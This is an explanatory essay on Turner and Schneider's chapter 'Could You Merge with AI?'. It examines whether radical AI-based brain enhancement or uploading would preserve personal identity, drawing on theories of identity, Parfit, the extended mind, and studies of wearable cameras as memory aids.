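# Turner and Schneider's "Could You Merge with AI?": brain enhancement, uploading and personal identity

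## The chapter, its question and the ideas it relies on

*Could You Merge With AI?* (2020) is a chapter by the philosophers Cody Turner and Susan Schneider in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. It discusses radical brain enhancement, which means using artificial intelligence to rebuild a human mind, either by putting chips in the brain or by uploading (the hypothetical transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer). Some technologists recommend merging with AI to live far longer and keep up with intelligent machines. Turner and Schneider ask whether a person who merged with AI would still exist afterwards to enjoy these benefits.

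Turner and Schneider's running example is the Center for Mind Design, a medical enhancement center in 2045 that sells improvements to the brain. Its Human Calculator gives customers savant-level mathematical ability, and its Zen Garden gives them the meditative states of a Zen master. According to rumor, if clinical trials go well, the center will soon also sell Merge, a bundle of enhancements that gradually augments all of a customer's mental functions and moves them to the cloud over five years. Turner and Schneider do not describe the engineering, but they later assume that Merge replaces parts of the brain with AI components, and much of their case depends on that assumption.

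Turner and Schneider claim that nobody knows whether Merge would kill its buyer. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time, at least one leading theory implies that the buyer would die, and Turner and Schneider find it hard to imagine an experiment that could settle which theory is right. So they provisionally recommend that people avoid enhancements that replace brain tissue and prefer biological methods or devices that work alongside an intact brain. But a drastic enough change might end a person even without removing any neurons. They remain tentative to the last page, where they say only that enhancements that keep the brain and preserve mental continuity "may be safest".

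### The authors and *Artificial You*

Schneider had worked on the problem since at least 2012, when she and Joseph Corabi published an article on the metaphysics of uploading. The chapter draws most heavily on her *Artificial You* (2019), a book for general readers whose fifth chapter is also titled "Could You Merge with AI?". According to the Library of Congress' *25 for 25, "Artificial You"*, the book opens in the same shop in the same year, but the menu has one more item, Hive Mind, which lets you experience the inner thoughts of people you love. Some sentences of the joint chapter, including its warning about trading away what makes you yourself, also appear almost word for word in *Should You Merge With A.I.?*, an opinion essay that Schneider published in 2019. The chapter's sixth and longest section is about diaries, phones and wearable cameras as aids to memory, and no chapter title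 in the book corresponds to it.

Schneider taught philosophy and cognitive science at the University of Connecticut when the book came out, according to ORBITER's *Your Brain, AI, and the Future*. She later held a NASA chair in astrobiology at the Library of Congress and became founding director of the Center for the Future Mind at Florida Atlantic University.

Schneider is cautious about enhancement, but she shares many of the aims of transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to extend their lives and abilities far beyond present human limits. In *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, an interview with the science writer John Horgan, she still calls herself a transhumanist and hopes for cures, radical life extension and richer mental lives. She doubts that uploading would deliver them. Discussing the television comedy *Upload*, in which a dying man moves his mind into a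 digital afterlife, she told Horgan that the real man died on the scanning table and that the scan produced at best a double. The joint chapter is less definite and leaves the outcome of uploading open. Schneider also admitted in the interview that if a brain tumor left her a month to live, she might try some brain chips anyway, because she would have little to lose.

The word "singularity" in the chapter's subtitle refers to a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses human intelligence, with unpredictable effects on civilization. The term comes from the physics of black holes, where the normal laws break down. Turner and Schneider take rapid progress seriously because of commercial and military investment in AI and a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The most-cited AI researchers in that survey gave a 50 percent chance that AI would carry out most human professions at least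 as well as a typical human by 2050, and a 90 percent chance by 2070. The chapter's argument about survival doesn't depend on these forecasts, but they explain why Turner and Schneider think the question is worth asking now. They borrow the phrase "Jetsons Fallacy" from the historian Michael Bess for the assumption, common in science fiction, that machines will advance while the human brain stays as it is. In the published abstract (Schneider and Turner, 2020), they expect that AI-based brain enhancements may become commonplace over the next 30 to 50 years.

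### Six kinds of enhancement

Turner and Schneider define a cognitive or perceptual enhancement as anything that extends a person's mental or sensory capacities by improving the systems that process information. They contrast it with therapy, which corrects a problem. A memory chip would be therapy for a patient with amnesia and enhancement for a healthy student. They concede that the distinction is controversial and that some philosophers reject it, because many cases are hard to classify. The distinction matters little to the question of survival, because a chip that replaces a given piece of brain replaces it in both the patient and the student.

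They sort the methods of enhancement into six kinds:

- Brain implants that use AI. Most current work is therapeutic, and their main example is an artificial hippocampus from Theodore Berger's laboratory at the University of Southern California, intended for people who cannot form new memories. (The hippocampus is a structure deep in the brain that lays memories down.)
- Drugs, such as Adderall, which some people take off label to sharpen attention. The authors also list metformin, taken in the hope of a longer life, although that hardly fits their own definition of a cognitive enhancement.
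- External devices, from diaries and phones to navigation systems and the internet. The authors put brain-computer interfaces here too.
- Biological methods, including genetics and nanotechnology, to prolong the life of the brain, augment parts of it or alter the genes of future children.
- Education and mental training, down to learned tricks for remembering things.
- Uploading, the most speculative of the six, after which the mind might live in a virtual world or in a computer that controls a robot or a biological body.

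This classification groups methods by technique, but the distinction that matters most later is between methods that leave the brain in place and methods that remove some of it. Drugs, schooling and diaries leave it in place, uploading abandons it, and implants can do either, since a chip may send signals to living neurons or replace neurons that a surgeon has taken out. Merging with AI seems to combine implants with uploading, one stage at a time.

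### The technology in late 2026

The brain implants now in people record from or stimulate brain tissue but do not replace it. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, implanted its first device in a person, Noland Arbaugh, on January 28, 2024. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how the company's robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into Arbaugh's motor cortex, where they pick up signals from nearby neurons and let him move a cursor by thought. Neuralink now has more than 30 participants. In late November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration gave it permission for a larger trial in people with the paralyzing disease ALS, according to Dent's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). The permission covers only the trial, and the implant remains investigational, Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer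 Chips in Human Brain*. By July, China's regulator had approved one implantable interface, made by the company Neuracle, according to 钱's *成立半年融资近6亿元* (2026). A newer company, Merge Labs, shares its name with the imaginary product, and OpenAI announced an investment in it in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026). Merge Labs has raised $252 million to read the brain by ultrasound, with added proteins that make neurons easier to detect, so that no hardware has to enter the tissue. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reports that most of the technology does not yet exist in usable form and that co-founder Alex Blania expects the work to take many years.

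Berger's line of research has also reached patients, though with a device that stimulates the hippocampus rather than the replacement that the phrase "artificial hippocampus" suggests. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), including Berger, worked with 14 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate their seizures. The team recorded each patient's neurons during a picture-matching task and derived a pattern of electrical pulses for each of five categories, such as animals or tools. It then delivered those pulses while the patient looked at pictures, and later tested which ones the patient recognized. Memory changed significantly in 22.4 percent of the combinations of patient and category, with almost two improvements for every decline. Among patients with impaired memory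 who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, the ratio was more than four to one. Clinicians removed the electrodes once the monitoring was over. An earlier trial of a related method, in eight patients, found an improvement of about 35 percent, but Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, caution that nobody has yet shown how far the effect generalizes. Engineers in this field do speak of replacement, as when *Advances in neuroprostheses* states the aim to "replace impaired nodes within memory circuits", but the method it describes routes signals around damaged tissue.

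Uploading is much further off. A human brain is about 1,000 times the scale of a mouse brain, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), and even a complete map of its wiring would not by itself reveal how the neurons function. Scanning from outside the skull can cover the whole brain, but in the report's assessment, it will never resolve single neurons. Nobody today faces the choice given to the customer in the shop, and the nearest real devices lack the feature that worries Turner and Schneider most.

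### The worries the authors set aside

Much public debate about brain enhancement concerns its social effects, which Turner and Schneider cover briefly. If only the rich can afford enhancements, an intellectual gap may open between rich and poor. Schools, employers or governments might make chips compulsory and use them to collect data and track people. Hackers or companies might interfere with a person's thoughts or cut off access to an implant. Some also worry that enhancement would take away our humanity, because limitation and vulnerability are part of being human and may sustain virtues such as humility. The bioethicist Daniel Callahan objected on related grounds to any attempt to extend the human lifespan. Transhumanists reply that enhancement should be optional and that they would also consider a dystopia of forced implants a failure.

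Schneider takes the social dangers seriously, and in the interview with Horgan she adds that students and workers might feel pressure to enhance themselves to compete. But the chapter's main argument is that Merge might fail even if society dealt with all these dangers. Merge could be medically safe and free from abuse by governments and companies, and the superintelligent being at the end of the five years might still be somebody else.

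### Identity, essential properties and the four theories

That possibility depends on a particular sense of "same". Philosophers use "personal identity" to mean what makes a person at one time the very same individual as a person at another time, rather than just someone similar. Two copies of a newspaper can match in every letter and still be two newspapers, while a single copy that yellows in the sun is still the same copy. Likewise, a customer of Merge could change greatly and still be the same person, or could cease to exist and leave behind a perfect likeness.

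Which of these happens depends on the customer's essential properties, the features they must have for as long as they exist. Schneider points out in an essay for Nautilus that if you were simply the physical stuff that made up your body and brain in first grade, you would have ceased to exist long ago, because that stuff is no longer here. Knowingly giving up an essential property to become more intelligent would be "tantamount to suicide", in the chapter's phrase, and someone who gave one up unknowingly would die by mistake. The possible essential property that matters most for Merge is the substrate, the physical material that carries out mental processes, which is neurons in a human being and silicon in most computers. A person can perhaps move to a new substrate, but only if their current one is not essential to them.

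Turner and Schneider distinguish at least four influential approaches to what a person essentially is. Brain-based materialism holds that you are essentially your brain and body, so you cannot move to another substrate. Soul theories, which the authors call dualist, hold that you persist because an immaterial substance persists. Psychological theories, which go back to John Locke, explain your survival through mental features such as memories, beliefs and experiences. On the no-self view, which the authors trace to the Buddha, David Hume and Friedrich Nietzsche, the self is an illusion and there was never anyone who could survive or fail to survive.

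## Would you survive? The argument from personal identity

Someone can live a full life without deciding between the four theories. Turner and Schneider think that a customer considering Merge no longer could. Their argument has four steps:

1. A person who loses an essential property ceases to exist.
2. Merge would change a customer's substrate and perhaps much of their psychology, and the leading theories disagree about whether those features are essential.
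3. Nobody has settled which theory is right.
4. So nobody knows whether Merge would extend the customer's life or end it.

Step 1 follows from what "essential" means, so the argument depends on steps 2 and 3. Step 2 requires the theories to imply different conclusions about the same purchase, which is more than a general disagreement among philosophers.

As an illustration, take an invented customer called Ana. Each year the center moves a fifth of her mental functions to the cloud and removes the brain tissue that used to perform them. Memory goes first, followed by perception, language, reasoning, and finally emotion and personality. (Turner and Schneider give no schedule beyond the five years.)

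- **Brain-based materialism:** Ana is probably alive after the first year, like a patient who has lost part of the brain to surgery. After the fifth year she is dead, because she has no brain. She dies at some point in between, when too little of it remains, but nothing in the theory fixes when.
- **Soul theories:** The fraction moved is irrelevant. Ana survives for as long as her soul stays with the altered system, and she would need some reason to believe that it does, in the first year as much as in the fifth.
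- **The psychological continuity view:** Ana can survive all five years if she keeps enough of her memories, beliefs and personality. The upgrade is more dangerous to her than the move. If the new reasoning system of the fourth year sweeps away her old convictions and character, the continuity could break then.
- **The no-self view:** There is no Ana to lose in any year. She can decide on other grounds, such as the happiness of future beings.

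A brain-based materialist and a psychological theorist could therefore agree on every physical and mental fact about the fifth year and still disagree about whether Ana is alive. Asking her would not settle the question, because a perfect duplicate would also remember being Ana and insist that she had survived.

Step 3 is probably the weakest. Disagreement among experts does not prove that all of them are ignorant, and a philosopher with a good enough argument for one theory could accept the first two steps and reject the conclusion. Several people have offered such arguments.

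### Is the mind a program?

Advocates of merging tend to think the mind is like a program and the brain is the computer that happens to run it. Programs can move between computers, so on this view Ana would probably survive a change of hardware.

Turner and Schneider reply that a mind cannot be a program because programs are abstract, meaning that they have no location in space or time. A program is a list of instructions, and a line of code is like the equation 2 + 2 = 4, which doesn't cause anything to happen. Minds exist in time and their thoughts cause actions, as when Ana goes to the kitchen because she wants coffee.

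That works against anyone who literally identifies a mind with a list of instructions, but few people who make the comparison can mean that. They more likely mean a running program, which occupies a particular machine, takes time and can move a robot's arm. The chapter does not discuss this reply, but Schneider's book *Artificial You* does. According to a review in *The Philosophers' Magazine*, she accepts that a running program is a better candidate for a mind, because it is physical and has effects. She then argues that this proposal amounts to saying that a person is a pattern that must also follow a continuous path through space and time, and that this creates a problem for uploading.

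If someone starts the same code on a second machine, there are two runs, and switching off the first does not turn the second into the first. If Ana is a run, her survival depends on whether that run continues while the center changes its hardware. The argument about abstract programs removes one quick reason for thinking Merge is safe, but it leaves open whether the run continues, so it does not show that Merge kills.

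Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, connects uploading with abstract things in another way. Goldwater recalls wondering as a child why a sheet of paper was still there after somebody had faxed it. A fax machine sends only information, which the receiving machine prints on different paper. Uploading also sends only information, so a computer could receive Ana only if she were the information in her brain rather than the brain itself. Scanning every page of a novel preserves the novel, but scanning a painting preserves only an image of it. If people are like novels, Ana could have many instances, just as a novel can have many copies, and none would be more genuine than the others.

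Goldwater concludes that only abstract things can be uploaded. Combined with Turner and Schneider's premise that minds are not abstract, this implies that nobody can upload a mind. But Goldwater doesn't endorse that premise, and suggests how a defender of uploading might resist it. Authors revise novels, so perhaps abstract things can change. An abstract person might also act through a physical body, much as a believer in souls can say "I run fast" although only the body runs. Goldwater does not consider these replies decisive, and a defender of uploading would still have to explain how a person could be in many places at once.

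### Jake Sullivan and the copying problem

The possibility of several Anas is the basis of Schneider's best-known objection to uploading. She and Turner mention the objection in only one sentence of their chapter, near the end, about "reduplication problems", but she gives the full argument in her book.

There she argues against patternism, the computational form of the psychological continuity view. On this view, you are the pattern of your brain's processing, including your senses, memory, attention and reasoning. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a prominent transhumanist, compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The molecules change every millisecond, but the pattern can last for years.

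In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an excerpt from the book, Schneider tests patternism on Jake Sullivan, the hero of Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake has an inoperable brain tumor. A company called Immortex offers to scan his brain and transfer its configuration to an android, which will take over his possessions and legal identity while the original Jake lives out his days in a colony on the moon. Jake lies down in the scanner looking forward to his new life. When a doctor tells him he can come out, he finds that he still has the same body and the same tumor, and that the android has the life he paid for.

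The android and the man on the moon both have Jake's pattern, so patternism implies that both are Jake. But then they would be the same person, which is absurd because one is dying and the other is not. Schneider concludes that having the right pattern cannot be enough to make someone Jake.

"Could You Merge with AI?" then considers adding a requirement to patternism that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time, as ordinary people and objects do. The man who leaves the scanner and flies to the moon has such a path. If the android were Jake, Jake would have lived for 42 years in one body and then jumped instantly to another place. The revised patternism therefore identifies the man on the moon as Jake. But under this requirement, the company could not promise survival through any upload that breaks the path, even if it destroys the original and leaves no rival.

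Instead of accepting that repair, a patternist could adopt the closest-continuer theory, which Chalmers (2014) describes in *Mind Uploading*. On this theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. The android would be Jake if the original had died in the scanner, but not if he had walked out. This prevents there from being two Jakes, but it makes whether the android is Jake depend on what happened to somebody else. Chalmers notes that some philosophers will find that unacceptable.

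### Does replacing the brain slowly make a difference?

Gradual replacement seems to avoid the copying problem, because no scanner produces a second Jake and the system in his skull follows a continuous path through space and time while its parts change.

Chalmers gives the standard argument that a person would survive gradual brain replacement. Engineers replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do exactly the same job, until after 100 months no biological brain remains. It is hard to believe that any single month kills him. If he is the same person after each month as before it, then the person at the end is Dave, because identity carries over from step to step. Anyone who rejects this conclusion seems to have to say that one of the months kills him. If the engineers instead replaced one neuron at a time, the loss of a single neuron would have to be fatal.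 In that case, the ordinary death of neurons might be killing people without anyone noticing.

One could resist this argument by saying that survival comes in degrees and that Dave fades out over the 100 months. Chalmers admits this possibility but asks why the normal replacement of matter in our brains would not have the same effect. He also argues that if Dave stays conscious throughout, a single stream of consciousness connects the beginning to the end, which he considers very strong evidence of survival. This argument assumes that the silicon preserves consciousness, which Turner and Schneider do not take for granted. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate to undergo a procedure that destroyed the brain and built a copy from a scan.

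Ana is a harder case than Dave, because Merge improves her functions as it moves them. Chalmers thinks a person could also survive a gradual redesign if each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. But many such steps can still lead to someone with almost nothing in common with the original customer.

In their 2012 article, Corabi and Schneider were pessimistic about both methods. They objected that in a sudden upload the person would have to get from brain to computer without passing through the space between. They thought gradual uploading faced the same problem and, as Goldwater reports, expected a "dramatic moment" at which the computer assembled the data and the duplicate came into existence. Chalmers answered that there would be no such moment, because each artificial neuron takes over from a biological one while the rest of the brain keeps working.

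They seem to have had different procedures in mind, and Turner and Schneider's description of Merge fits either. If the center stores Ana's functions on a server year by year and switches the whole system on at the end, Corabi and Schneider's objection applies. So does the copying problem, since the center could switch on two such systems. If each transferred function instead keeps exchanging signals with what remains of her brain, her case is much closer to Dave's.

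Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that you would survive either both methods or neither. They link the two methods through an imaginary procedure that replaces every neuron at the same instant, and they assume all three procedures produce physically identical artificial brains.

Turner and Schneider first argue that distance doesn't matter to survival. Scan-and-copy builds the new brain across the room, or perhaps on another planet, while instant replacement builds it in the skull. But even an artificial neuron in the skull sits some 10 to 100 microns from the one it replaces, so both procedures move the brain's functions, and they think it would be arbitrary to say that a person survives a move of a certain length but not a slightly longer one. They make the same argument about speed. Replacing a brain in 100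 days would mean replacing about 10,000 neurons every second, and doing it in one day would mean about a million per second. They see no reason why survival should stop at a particular rate. If neither distance nor speed matters, gradual replacement and scan-and-copy must have the same result, whether survival or death.

One of their supporting points is weak. They add up the tiny displacements of billions of neurons to get hundreds or thousands of kilometers, and ask what difference a few more meters could make. But this total doesn't mean that any neuron has moved far, just as a million people taking one step each doesn't mean that anyone has crossed a country. The argument about speed is more serious, and Weber responds to it directly in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*.

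Weber points out that the speed of replacement seems to matter for ordinary objects. A car that gets new parts over many years is still the same car, but if a mechanic threw away every part overnight and built the same model from new ones, the owner would have a different car. Weber explains this through immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states bring about its own later states. New parts can join this process, but they need time to become established parts of the object.

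In a toy model of the effect, an object has 100 parts, and a new part becomes established after three units of time. After ten units, 97 parts are established if one part changes per unit, 85 if five change, and 70 if ten change. If all the parts change at once, none are established, and the old object has done nothing to sustain the new one. Weber concludes that gradual replacement could leave a person with one continuing brain that slowly turns to silicon, while instant replacement and scan-and-copy would produce a second brain.

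I think this is the best available reason for treating the methods differently, but it will not reassure every customer. The three units of time are a stipulation, and nobody knows how long an artificial neuron would need to become part of a brain. Weber also accepts that there must be either a sharp cutoff or a range of borderline cases, and replies that we already put up with this for cars and trees. Someone who thinks living neurons are essential will deny that the silicon object is still the same brain. And Weber's artificial neurons stay connected as one piece of hardware, which may not be true of functions in the cloud.

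### Does identity matter?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which shaped much of this debate, Derek Parfit argued that whether the being at the end of the process is Ana may not be what she should care about. Suppose surgeons put each half of a person's brain into a separate body, and both halves continue to function well. The original person cannot be identical to both of the resulting people, because they are two different people. Yet if either half had failed, the other would have counted as the original person's survival, and it would be strange if the person died because both halves worked. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, which he called Relation R. One person can have this relation with two successors.

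Chalmers thinks this is an optimist's best answer to copying cases like Jake's, although it leaves awkward questions about which successor gets the original's house and friends. It is also a serious challenge to Turner and Schneider. Even if Ana loses an essential property, and so ceases to exist, Parfit could say she has lost little of importance as long as someone in the cloud continues her mental life. Comparing her choice to suicide would then be misleading. The chapter cites Parfit on psychological continuity but does not discuss this claim. Parfit's view would still not make every version of Merge acceptable, since a drastic redesign could also break the psychological connections.

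Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, defends a related position by distinguishing types from tokens. A Shakespeare play is a type, and each copy of it is a token. Walker accepts that uploading does not preserve the token, this particular person, but thinks preserving the type may be worth the loss. In Walker's thought experiment, you will have a massive stroke within twelve hours. Aliens can create a replica of you without the damaged arteries, but only one of the two bodies may live. In an informal poll, most people Walker asked wanted the replica to survive. Some of them may have been thinking of their families or unfinished work. Walker tries to exclude such motives by stipulating that the choice is selfish, but people may find it hard to set them aside.

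Coseru (2024), in *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity*, questions a different assumption, that a person is a thing whose parts engineers can replace. Coseru proposes that organisms, including people, are processes that persist by constantly rebuilding themselves, exchanging matter and energy with their surroundings. Kurzweil's stream is a similar idea, and Coseru acknowledges the resemblance to patternism. But unlike organisms, microchips do not maintain themselves, however faithfully they carry out a brain's pattern.

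Coseru goes too far in inferring that nobody can enhance a person's mind by augmenting, replacing or transferring its functioning parts. Stimulating the hippocampus has already improved some patients' memory, and nobody supposes that those patients stopped existing. A more modest claim is plausible, namely that Ana would no longer be the same organism once the system that runs her mind stopped maintaining itself as living tissue does. That would support the brain-based materialist's verdict on Merge without requiring Ana to keep any particular matter.

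### What philosophers believe

PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, which report the 2020 PhilPapers survey, show the disagreement in step 2. Of the 1,016 philosophers who answered a question on mind uploading, 54 percent accepted or leaned toward calling it death, and 27 percent called it survival. But of the 1,615 who answered a question on personal identity, 44 percent favored a psychological view, while only 19 percent favored a biological view and 15 percent thought that identity involves some further fact.

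The most popular theory of personal identity is the one most favorable to surviving an upload, yet most respondents think that uploading kills. Part of the explanation is that only 44 percent chose that theory, so most of those who think uploading kills could be people who didn't choose it. The two questions also had different numbers of respondents.

Another reason is that a psychological theorist can be a pessimist about uploading. Weber distinguishes a wide view, on which any causal link between earlier and later mental states is enough, from a narrow view, on which the same brain or other mental hardware must provide the link. Weber suggests that the narrow view, on which a person would not survive scan-and-copy, is the standard one. Supporters of psychological theories disagree about such cases. The 2009 PhilPapers survey asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds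 an exact duplicate from new matter. Chalmers reports that 67 percent of those who held a psychological view called this survival and 22 percent called it death.

Doubts about computers probably play a part as well. In 2020, 40 percent of respondents thought that the teletransporter kills, compared with 54 percent for uploading. A teletransporter at least produces another living brain, but some philosophers may doubt that a digital emulation would be conscious at all. The survey described uploading only as the replacement of a brain by a digital emulation, without saying whether this would be instant or take several years, so we can't tell how many of the 54 percent would also expect Merge to kill Ana.

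## Memory devices, lifelogs and brain chips if identity is psychological

Turner and Schneider next suppose that a psychological theory of identity is true and that people who use AI-based enhancements stay conscious. They ask whether technology could then strengthen the psychological links that keep a person in existence. They start with devices people already own, such as diaries, phones and wearable cameras, and apply their conclusions to brain chips.

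The meaning of "strengthen" is unclear here, because being the same person is all or nothing. Someone with an excellent memory is no more identical to their younger self than a forgetful person is to theirs. But the number of links between earlier and later mental states can vary, and Turner and Schneider seem to mean that the more memories and traits Ana keeps through a drastic enhancement, the less likely it is to end her existence.

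### Links that hold and stories that people build

According to Turner and Schneider, all defenders of the psychological continuity view treat memory as a necessary link between a person's earlier and later mental states, and some think it is the only link that counts. A person doesn't have to do anything for these links to exist. If Ana remembers her first day at school, the link exists even if she has never thought about what that day meant to her.

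The philosophers Marya Schechtman and Anthony Rudd defend the narrative view. They agree that such links are necessary, but think a person also needs a story that orders the events of their life and picks out the important ones. Rudd compares this story to the soul in Descartes' philosophy because it gives a person a similar sense of unity, without being an immaterial thing. Schechtman compares an archive with a biography, as Heersmink (2016) explains in *Distributed selves*. An archive contains all the facts about someone, but a sense of the person emerges only when a biographer interprets those facts. Most people are their own biographers and keep revising their story.

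In the netn.fi interview *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, Schechtman describes a person's story as mostly implicit, a running sense of where one is in one's life that affects how one experiences everything else. Ana would therefore not need to be able to recite hers. The story also has to fit the basic facts, so nobody can become someone else by inventing a past.

Schechtman also told netn.fi that she now separates the "moral self", who can be held responsible for what she does, from the "basic person". Only the moral self needs the ability to form a narrative. Someone with dementia may gradually lose that ability and remain a basic person. Turner and Schneider describe only her earlier theory, which lacks this distinction. On Schechtman's current view, if a device damaged Ana's narrative, Ana would lose something she cares about greatly, but she would still exist.

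### Carr's objection and Otto's notebook

The writer Nicholas Carr argues in *The Shallows* that people who outsource their memory to a machine also give up part of their intellect and even their identity. In his view, the internet lets people store less in their own heads, so they know less and become less autonomous, meaning less able to think without devices. Heersmink cites some evidence that people do store less in their own heads. In one set of findings, people put less effort into memorizing information they expected to find again. In another study, museum visitors remembered less about objects they had photographed than about objects they had not.

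Turner and Schneider doubt that the internet makes people less knowledgeable, since people can remember what they look up. But their main reply is that even if Carr is right about autonomy, he could be wrong about identity. On the continuity view, a phone that reminds its owner of a forgotten holiday adds a link to the past, even if the owner now relies on the phone more. This reply is sound, but it covers only the links that a device restores, and the museum study suggests that a device can also stop links from forming. Someone who is already losing their memory probably gains overall, while a healthy person who photographs everything might not.

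Turner and Schneider illustrate their reply with a patient who has Alzheimer's disease, and refer to a famous fictional one, Otto, from Clark and Chalmers's *The extended mind* (1998). Clark and Chalmers imagine that Otto and a woman named Inga both want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto looks up the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. They use the example to support the extended mind thesis, that parts of a mind can lie outside the body.

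Not every notebook qualifies as part of its owner's mind. Otto's does because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get at the information, and trusts it automatically. He also wrote each entry because he had consciously accepted it, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this condition is required.

Whether the extended mind thesis is true affects how autonomous Otto is. If his notebook is merely a tool, he depends on an external object to think, even though it also lets him get around by himself. If it is part of his mind, he depends only on himself, as Inga does, and Turner and Schneider conclude that the notebook arguably makes him more autonomous. In the 2020 survey reported by PhilPeople, 51 percent of 952 philosophers accepted or leaned toward the thesis, and 37 percent were against it.

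Turner and Schneider say that Clark and Chalmers used Otto to argue for an extended mind rather than to show how a person can be preserved. But Clark and Chalmers end their paper by asking whether an extended mind implies an extended self, and answer that it seems so. Otto would then be a system made up of an organism and a notebook. That would help Turner and Schneider, because some of his psychological continuity would run through the notebook. It would also make him easier to injure, because anyone who destroyed the notebook would damage Otto. If he kept his notes in software, a company might damage him by changing it. Babushkina and Votsis (2021), in *Disruption, technology and the question of (artificial) identity*, give a similar warning about people who pair closely with smart devices.

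Otto's case is a weaker answer to Carr's complaint about the internet. Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail several of their conditions for most users. For example, a web page that Ana reads for the first time isn't there because she once accepted what it says. Another limitation is that Otto's notebook contains facts such as addresses, whereas theories of identity that emphasize memory are mostly about remembering experiences. A camera seems better suited to preserving those.

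### Do photographs preserve the past better than memory does?

Turner and Schneider argue that digital records may have an advantage over memory. They rely on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who claimed in 1984 that when we look at photographs of our dead relatives, we literally see them, much as we see distant things through a telescope. Cohen and Meskin set out Walton's reasons in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*. If your great-grandmother had smiled, the photograph would have shown a smile whatever the photographer believed, whereas a painting depends on what the painter believed. Also, when people misidentify something in a photograph, they tend to confuse it with things that look similar, as they do in ordinary vision.

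Biological memories, by contrast, probably only represent past events. Turner and Schneider suggest, following Plato, that a representation is less real than what it represents. A photograph that gives access to the past itself would then be more "real" than a memory, which they take as further support for the idea that devices can strengthen identity.

Cohen and Meskin reject Walton's claim, arguing that a process counts as seeing only if it carries information about where the object is relative to the viewer. A mirror does this, but a photograph of your grandmother stays the same as you carry it across a room, even though her direction from you changes. *Seeing Through Photographs* (2021) defends Walton's claim.

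But even if Walton is right, greater accuracy does not show greater continuity. Continuity links a person's own mental states, whereas Walton says that we see the scene in front of the lens. Someone who sees their great-grandmother in a photograph does not become psychologically continuous with her. A stranger's picture of Ana's wedding may be sharper than anything she remembers, but it did not come from her experience. Turner and Schneider themselves appeal to the causal theory of memory, on which a memory must be caused by the original experience. A camera around Ana's neck would have taken the same picture even if she had been asleep. But a vague and partly mistaken memory can still come from her experience and count as a link.

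A photograph could still strengthen continuity by reviving a memory. Psychologists have tested whether it does.

### Wearable cameras as memory aids

Turner and Schneider discuss SenseCam, a small camera developed at Microsoft that hangs around the neck. It takes a picture about every 30 seconds, and also when its sensors detect a change in, for example, light or temperature. *The use of a wearable camera improves autobiographical memory* (Woodberry, Browne and colleagues, 2015) reports a study of six people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease, who wore the camera during events they wanted to remember. A spouse or researcher noted 7 to 14 details of each event. Every two days for two weeks, the patients said what they remembered and then reviewed the images. For other events, they reviewed written notes for the same length of time.

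Five of the six patients remembered more as they kept reviewing the images, but only one improved with the notes. The reviews stopped after two weeks. Three months after the events, four of the five patients still in the study remembered more with the camera than with the notes, and on average they recalled more than three times as much. The study was tiny, the people testing the patients knew which method they had used, and two of the researchers worked for Microsoft.

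A larger randomized trial had similar results. In *The Cognitive Effects of Wearable Cameras in Mild Alzheimer Disease*, Silva, Pinho and colleagues assigned 51 patients to a camera, a memory training program or a written diary for six weeks. The camera group had the best autobiographical memory at the end of the six weeks and again six months later. In *It is not only memory*, the same team reports that the camera and training groups had fewer depressive symptoms than the diary group after treatment, but this gain had disappeared at six months. They found no effect on quality of life.

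Phone apps can also aid memory. The University of Toronto's *Smartphone app designed by U of T researchers can significantly improve memory* reports on HippoCamera, an app that replays recordings of everyday events. Regular users recalled over 50 percent more details about events they replayed than about events they only recorded. *An easy‐to‐use smartphone intervention that improves memory for real‐world recent events* (Barense and Hong, 2025) describes newer trials in a residential facility and with remote users, but says effective treatments for this kind of memory loss are scarce.

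So devices can probably help people keep links to their past, at least when some memory remains to revive. It is harder to tell whether patients remember the event or just the pictures. In the study by Woodberry and colleagues, the notes included some details that the camera had missed, such as the quality of a restaurant's food, but the recall scores did not count these separately.

Some patients may have no memory left to revive. A lifelog is a continuous first-person record of someone's experiences made by a wearable device. Heersmink argues that it can literally be such a patient's autobiographical memory, just as the notebook is Otto's memory for facts. A continuity theorist who accepts the causal theory of memory should hesitate to agree, because the lifelog's pictures are not caused by the patient's experience.

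### Who writes the story?

Lifelogs raise a further problem on the narrative view. Turner and Schneider describe them as devices that organize a person's memories into a story, as they think Facebook already does to some extent with people's pictures. If the device composes Ana's life story, she has less reason to compose it herself, and the story becomes a biography rather than an autobiography. Building a narrative seems to require thinking for oneself, so Carr's worry about autonomy could apply to identity after all.

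Turner and Schneider also give a more favorable reading. Perhaps all that matters is that Ana can explain how the events of her life are connected, whoever worked out the explanation. A lifelog could then support her narrative as a diary supports her memory. They do not choose between the two readings.

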